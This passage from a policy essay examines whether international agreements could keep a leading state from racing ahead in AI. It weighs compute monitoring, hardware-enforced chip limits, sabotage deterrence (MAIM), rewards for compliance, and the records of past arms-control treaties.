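Requiring a departing government to ship out its chips could still be useful against the country in the lead. If that country gave notice and kept its chips, it would be openly breaking the agreement from the first missed shipment, and the others would not have to wait for proof of a secret training run. They would also learn from twelve months of inspections what it had and where. But a leading country that foresaw this might give no notice. It could hide chips while still a member, as the German army hid weapons, or announce that it was suspending the treaty and close its data centres to inspectors the same day.

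States have given up weapons more readily when their rivals did so at the same time. The Washington treaty's parties scrapped ships together at the start, whereas Article XV would require one state to disarm at the end while the others kept their chips. Scher and colleagues suggest ways for states to give up control of their chips earlier. The United States and China could each install switches in the other's chip clusters that could permanently shut them down. New chips could require regular permission from several states to keep working, or the parties could place their most important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if a party left.

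Under any of these arrangements, a state's consent would matter much less when it gave notice to leave. But the leading state would have to accept the arrangement when it signed, and a government that thought it might later want to leave would have good reason to refuse.

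## Could monitoring, enforcement or shared gains hold an AI leader to an agreement?

An AI leader has no reason to use an exit clause if it would do no better outside the agreement. Researchers have proposed four ways to remove the advantage of leaving. Monitoring would let rivals respond before the leader got far ahead. Manufacturers could build the agreement's limits into AI chips. Rivals could threaten to disrupt any project that broke the limits. Finally, the agreement could reward the leader for staying, and states could sign it before any of them knew who would lead.

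### Monitoring computing power

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which sit in large buildings, use a lot of power and come from a few suppliers. Monitors can look for the buildings, count the chips and use the operators' records to work out how many calculations each training run involved.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, where an operation is a single addition or multiplication. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. These limits are strict. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations as the treaty would allow.

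Inspectors at registered sites would check whether the chips were training new models or only running existing ones. Intelligence agencies would look for unregistered sites, and a country would have 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected one. But the executive council would have to approve each of these inspections by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. A refusal would still alert the other side, and the draft lets both countries gather their own intelligence in addition to the treaty's.

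Better algorithms weaken any fixed limit on training computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need only 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without approval. A single invention can also lower the requirement suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it about sevenfold. Developers can also make a finished model more capable without a new training run by letting it compute for longer before it answers.

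The parties could keep lowering the limit, but eventually they would have to monitor ordinary computers. The draft therefore also bans research that would make AI more capable or easier to train. Monitors would interview researchers and keep track of where they worked. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough that governments could keep track of many of them. But a handful of people with ordinary computers could do some of the banned research.

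Monitoring can reduce what a leader gains by breaking the limit, although it cannot physically stop the leader. If rivals learned of a forbidden training run in its first days, they could restart their own projects before the leader had a better model.

Monitoring also runs into the transparency-security trade-off. In *Proving the Negative*, Mark Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, argues that better technology can make this trade-off worse. He considers a weaker bargain than a compute limit, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and a joint secretariat would compare the declarations with tamper-evident records from the chips. This would let both countries keep developing AI without taking each other by surprise.

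The same chips may serve customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. A rival with records of their use could learn how quickly a country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do secret work. It could learn more by combining the records with satellite pictures, power use and job advertisements. AI that is better at finding a forbidden run in such data is also better at finding these secrets, and a rival could store the data until it had AI that could extract more.

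Daley expects a feedback loop in which a government that fears spying restricts what it hands over, leaving doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand more access, which revives the fear of spying. Something similar happened in early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban and the United States wanted seven. No instrument could determine how much doubt each government should accept. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that required inspections to verify.

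Satellites had the opposite effect in the Cold War, because they made it possible to limit missiles without giving inspectors access. This is partly because of the weapon involved. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) sorts 24 technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely armed forces and the economy use them. Long-range missiles are easy to recognise and have few uses. Military uses of AI are hard to tell from civilian ones, and AI has uses almost everywhere, which puts it in the paper's "dead zone" for arms control. Daley places large data centres between these extremes, because they are visible industrial sites even if the work done in them is not visible. Computing power is therefore easier to limit than military AI, at least while frontier training needs so much of it.

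Daley wants monitoring systems that separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected country check what the systems collect. He admits that nobody has shown this would work against a determined state. Even if it did, the leader would need a reason to accept it. The early warning that monitoring provides is useful to a state that might fall behind or a leader that doubts its lead will last. But a state that expects a lasting monopoly would lose part of its advantage by warning its rivals, so Daley concludes that it would have no incentive to take part.

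### Limits built into the chips

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips that states could use to enforce an agreement. Each chip would come in a tamper-resistant case with a secure processor that observes or controls what the chip does.

In a verification-only agreement, the processor would prove what the chip had computed. The owner could still break the rules, and other states would have to respond by their own means. In what Aarne and Petrie call a ruleset agreement, the processor would block forbidden computations. The owner could not change the rules alone, because the processor would accept new ones only if all or most of the parties had digitally signed them.

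A ruleset is an attractive way to hold a leader to an agreement because the leader's chips would stay locked after its government changed its mind. To escape, the leader would have to break the locks or make new chips without them. No country has every part of the supply chain for the most advanced chips, so making new ones would take time, which would give other states a chance to respond.

Each side would first have to trust the secure processor, since the country that designed it might have hidden a weakness in it. People have long suspected the American National Security Agency of doing this with encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs each supply a processor, and that the chip shut down if their results differ. Inspectors would also test a random sample of chips. If they tested one in a thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one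 of a thousand doctored chips. Older chips would have no such processors, so monitors would have to track them separately.

To judge when a state would stay in such an agreement, Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of two rivals. If either breaks the agreement, both race. Staying in is worth 1 to each side, and a state keeps to the agreement if:

**W × (1 − d) × p < 1**

Here W is the value of winning the race, d is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe for both, and p is the chance that the first state to break the agreement wins if there is no catastrophe. Losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing. Aarne and Petrie's example sets W at 1.5 and d at 10 per cent, so a state stays in the agreement unless it thinks p is above 74 per cent. The table applies the formula to four invented cases.

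| Situation | W | d | p | Value of breaking the agreement | What the state does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals are level | 1.5 | 10% | 50% | 0.68 | Stays |
| The state is the clear favourite | 1.5 | 10% | 80% | 1.08 | Breaks away |
| The favourite fears catastrophe more | 1.5 | 20% | 80% | 0.96 | Stays |
| A slight favourite puts more value on winning | 2 | 10% | 60% | 1.08 | Breaks away |

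Aarne and Petrie think that even a state with an 80 per cent chance of winning might join an agreement, given plausible values. With the values in their example it would not, because the chance of catastrophe is below the roughly 17 per cent needed to make joining worthwhile. If the risk were high enough, even a state certain of winning would stay in the agreement. Aarne and Petrie give this threshold as 1/W, but their inequality implies 1 − 1/W, which is one in three when W is 1.5.

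In the model, defeat by a rival is also no better than catastrophe, which Aarne and Petrie recognise is unrealistic. If a loser could expect half of what it had under the agreement, the 74 per cent threshold would fall to 61 per cent, because a state that thinks it could live with losing has less to fear from a race.

Aarne and Petrie judge that verification-only agreements would probably be more stable than rulesets. If one side broke a verification-only agreement, the other could start racing at once, which would keep p close to 50 per cent. Under a ruleset, a state that had secretly found a way round the locks could race while its rival's chips were still locked.

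Aarne and Petrie see an exception if a brief violation could be decisive, since verification alone would not prevent it. With near-instant monitoring, the violator would have to win within hours, which they did not find plausible in 2025. Verification-only agreements could also collapse suddenly, because every chip would still be able to do forbidden work. Once one side broke away, both could race at full capacity.

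The case for verification alone assumes rivals of roughly equal strength. If the leader had three times as many chips, its rival would probably lose even if it responded the same day. Verification alone is therefore weakest against a state with a large lead. A ruleset would constrain that state better, but this would also make the state less willing to sign one.

### Threats from other states

If rivals could not restrain a leader with inspections or locked chips, they might threaten to stop it by force. Article XII of the MIRI draft sets conditions for "protective actions" that a party could take against states inside or outside the agreement. Except in an emergency, the party would first have to try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. Any attack would have to be proportionate and end once the danger had passed. The attacker would have to explain publicly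 what it was targeting and what would make it stop, and the executive council would review the action afterwards.

The other parties would promise not to retaliate against an action that met these conditions. This might work against a small country that had defied both the United States and China. But the United States would also be promising to accept a Chinese attack on an American data centre if the attack met the conditions. It is hard to imagine the Senate approving that promise or an American president keeping it.

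A related proposal needs no treaty. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that great powers would sabotage any rival AI project that seemed about to let its owner dominate them. They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends the idea. Large data centres are hard to hide or protect, so each side could disrupt the other's work, and a state that expected sabotage would not try to dominate the others.

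Hendrycks and Khoja want the two sides to discuss in advance which activities would provoke a response, and to start with mild responses. Their main example of a forbidden activity is AI research done entirely by AI systems. They expect states to consider sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, and think warnings that both sides understand would be safer than improvised attacks. This is their best argument, since a state that expected a rival to dominate it would have an obvious motive to act. They also hope that such threats would lead states to prefer verified agreements.

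Several critics doubt that rivals could see enough of each other's progress to act at the right moment. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that stability depends on each side having enough visibility into the other's work and enough ability to sabotage it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal assumes. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* points out that such schemes also assume rivals can recognise a dangerous level of progress and interrupt it in time.

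One critic, David Abecassis, warns that AI systems doing their own research might reach superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most forecasts allow months or years, but if those forecasts are wrong, the threat would fail when it was most needed.

Another critic is Wildeford, who wrote *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. He and Oscar Delaney question whether either country could gain a decisive lead when the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research could greatly widen a gap of months. If Wildeford and Delaney are right, rivals would have less reason to carry out their threat of sabotage, but the leader would also have less reason to race.

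Michael Mazarr, a strategist at the research organisation RAND, doubts that the threat is believable. He argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons. He also sees no obvious point at which to attack, so each side would watch the other anxiously and might start a war by mistake. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race itself creates these dangers. That is partly true, but a policy of threatening attacks gives each side another reason to fear the other's intentions.

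Karl Mueller, another RAND strategist, argues in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that an attack large enough to cripple American AI would risk retaliation by American nuclear and conventional forces. Small or deniable attacks carry less risk but would probably do less damage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that covert sabotage may become infeasible as surveillance and computer security improve. Rivals would then have only missile strikes to threaten, which would be dangerously unstable.

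The leader can weaken the threat by protecting its data centres and spreading them out. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient, partly to deter attacks. Mazarr wants similar protection, along with formal commitments by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat heavy protection as a sign of hostile intent, but an AI company also has to protect its models from thieves. A leader could therefore remove much of its rivals' power to punish it while claiming, perhaps honestly, that it was only improving security.

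### Rewards for staying

Aarne and Petrie's model suggests that a follower could keep a leader in an agreement by offering it something in return. In the table, the clear favourite gets 1.08 from breaking the agreement and 1 from staying, so an added benefit worth a little more than 0.08 would keep it in. The follower might offer access to its markets, materials for making chips or a concession in another dispute. It would have good reason to, because if there were no catastrophe, the leader would win the race in four cases out of five.

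An offer that small is enough only if the leader is no more than moderately confident of winning. If it were certain to win, breaking away would be worth 1.35, and the follower would have to add more than a third to the value of the agreement. The follower would also have to offer more as the leader's advantage grew, so an offer that satisfied the leader one year might not satisfy it the next.

The leader could also share its gains with the followers, so that they had less reason to race or attack. Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests giving compliant states early access to commercial AI products and some knowledge of how the systems work. He would also make access to the next generation of chips depend on compliance. A leader might prefer this to leaving the agreement, because it would keep selling to the whole world without fearing sabotage.

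A promise to share later is much harder to believe. Until it has a decisive lead, the leader needs the followers' restraint and can offer a share of future wealth in return. After that, the followers have nothing left to withhold if it breaks its promise. Hendrycks and Khoja make a similar point about security, saying that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

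Aarne and Petrie discuss a promise that might be easier to verify. A leader would use the secure processors to show that it was not developing weapons that threatened other states' nuclear deterrents. But the promise could cover only weapons that people had already thought of. By the time someone invented others, the followers would be far behind and in a weak position to object. They therefore expect followers to use their bargaining power early to press for an arrangement that keeps the balance of power from shifting at all. The leader would much rather make promises about weapons and keep its lead.

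Mueller advises that rewards work best when they are ongoing and depend on good behaviour. For AI, this means sharing the gains in instalments from the start. For example, a leader might provide computing power each month in exchange for that month's inspections and market access. Neither side would have to trust a distant promise, because each could stop as soon as the other did. However, this exchange holds the leader to the agreement only while it still wants something from the followers, and a leader with a decisive lead might not.

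What an AI leader shares also matters. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, warn that sharing spreads dangerous technology. They cite Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share nuclear materials and expertise for peaceful uses. Some of the technology and trained people later ended up in weapons programmes, including India's. A leader could avoid part of this risk by sharing medicines or supervised use of a model instead of the model itself, but the followers would then depend on a service that the leader could switch off.

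Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a different kind of shared benefit in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Leading states and companies would form an "AI cartel" that set common standards for military AI, such as distinct hardware or technical markers, to distinguish it from civilian AI. Companies would join to win government business and avoid exclusion from valuable markets. A leader might accept this more readily than a compute limit because the cartel would not restrict how fast it developed AI. The cartel would therefore do little to prevent a decisive lead.

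### Signing before anyone knows who will lead

States may find it easier to agree on limits while each of them could still lose. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that matched recent American ones, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argued in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that the rational American response was to collaborate with China. Many Americans concluded instead that their country had to race harder.

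The formula shows why timing matters. If each side thinks it has an even chance of winning, racing is worth 0.68 to both, and both would sign. If one side later has an 80 per cent chance of winning, it would reject the same terms.

Overconfidence can keep both governments from signing even when the outcome of the race is truly uncertain. Suppose each believes it has a 75 per cent chance of winning. They cannot both be right, but racing seems worth slightly more than 1 to each, so neither signs. The American government has reason to be confident in its chips, and the Chinese government in its ability to catch up.

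Signing early does not solve the commitment problem either. It helps states reach an agreement, but a state that later pulls ahead has as much reason to leave as it would have had to refuse to sign. To last, the agreement would have to include something the leader could not easily undo, such as locked chips. A state unsure whether it would lead might accept locks on everyone's chips as insurance. But it would have to accept them before the technology was ready, since the designs and testing arrangements that Aarne and Petrie describe do not yet exist at the necessary scale.

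### Would China cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg reject all such agreements. In their view, China wants AI arms control because it is behind and would like to slow its rivals, and because it intends to cheat. They argue that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that its own members did not. They cite Germany under the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union in the Cold War as earlier examples.

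Their concern has a basis, since both countries cheated on a large scale and a secret AI project would be easier to disguise than an army. But the German case does not support their explanation that politics overrides treaties in states without the rule of law. Germany cheated in the 1920s even though it had an elected parliament and independent courts. Its rivals had not limited their own forces in return, whereas an AI agreement would also limit the United States, and China could lose that benefit by cheating.

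Dodge and Hochberg also acknowledge that other countries knew of the German violations but lacked the political will to punish them. This is evidence more about enforcement than detection, and it suggests that, no matter who is tempted to cheat, an AI agreement needs penalties that its members will actually impose.

The Soviet Union, and later Russia, was more likely to cheat on arms control treaties when it had a better chance of hiding the violation. Moscow destroyed its banned missiles under the INF Treaty while inspectors were watching, then broke the treaty after inspections ended. It also broke the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections, and the ABM Treaty, which relied on satellites for verification. A prediction about whether China would keep an AI agreement should therefore depend on how well others could monitor its compliance.

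Vaynman and Volpe offer a better test, because their cases include talks on different weapons between the same two rivals. In June 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting long-range missiles, but they made little progress in talks on weapons that attack satellites. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans said it was not a weapon but struggled to prove it. The difficulty of telling a weapon from a civilian spacecraft explains why one negotiation succeeded and the other failed better than the character of the Soviet government, which was the same in both.

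This weakens Dodge and Hochberg's argument but partly supports their conclusion. They point out that the same AI model can draft a legal brief and then help with a cyberattack, without any change that an inspector could see. If that makes verification impossible, an agreement would fail between any two rivals, honest or not. This objection is stronger against limits on how states use AI than against limits on very large training runs, which leave more physical evidence.

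Their alternative is for the United States to deny China advanced chips, chipmaking tools and access to foreign data centres. They cite estimates that the American advantage in these would last five to ten years. But denial is also hard to monitor. Their own examples include smuggled servers and Chinese organisations seeking to rent restricted chips through cloud services. Denial also gives China no reason to restrain itself once it can make its own chips.

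### What would bind the United States?

Dodge and Hochberg believe that American institutions rule out cheating. This is too strong, since two American aircraft carriers exceeded the Washington treaty's limits. A free press, courts and whistleblowers would still make a large secret AI project riskier for an American government than for a Chinese one. But an American leader would not need to cheat, because the law that makes American companies obey a treaty does not stop a president from leaving it.

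Congress could make leaving the treaty harder by writing a compute limit into domestic law. Companies would then have to obey the limit until Congress repealed it, even if a president withdrew from the treaty. That would protect the agreement from a sudden decision by one president, but not from a broad American consensus that the country was about to win.

American allies have some power over the United States, because its companies depend on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines for their most advanced chips. If those suppliers cut off a country that left the agreement, it would soon struggle to expand its computing capacity. But Taiwan relies on the United States for protection against China, and the Netherlands relies on it through NATO. They would be unlikely to side with China unless American behaviour alarmed them more than China's did. The United States would also keep the chips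 it already had, which might be enough for a short contest.

American leaders might also decide that winning was worth less than they had hoped. James Fearon, who developed the theory of commitment problems, argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that AI will not free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. If the American government believed this, it would expect to gain less from a lead and have less reason to leave an agreement. But company executives who want investors have an incentive to describe the gains from winning as enormous, and Mueller notes that they are heard more widely on this subject than the government is.

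Fear of losing control of AI would restrain a leader even if no other country could punish it. In Aarne and Petrie's example, the country with an 80 per cent chance of winning a race stays in the agreement if it thinks the race has more than a 17 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. Scher and colleagues quote Anthropic's Dario Amodei as putting the chance that AI goes catastrophically wrong at 10 to 25 per cent. That range includes the threshold, but he was not estimating the danger of a race in particular, and a president, who might see less danger, would decide whether to leave. This restraint would weaken as developers became better at controlling their systems, because the leader would have less to fear from racing, but the states it left behind would be in as much danger of domination as before.
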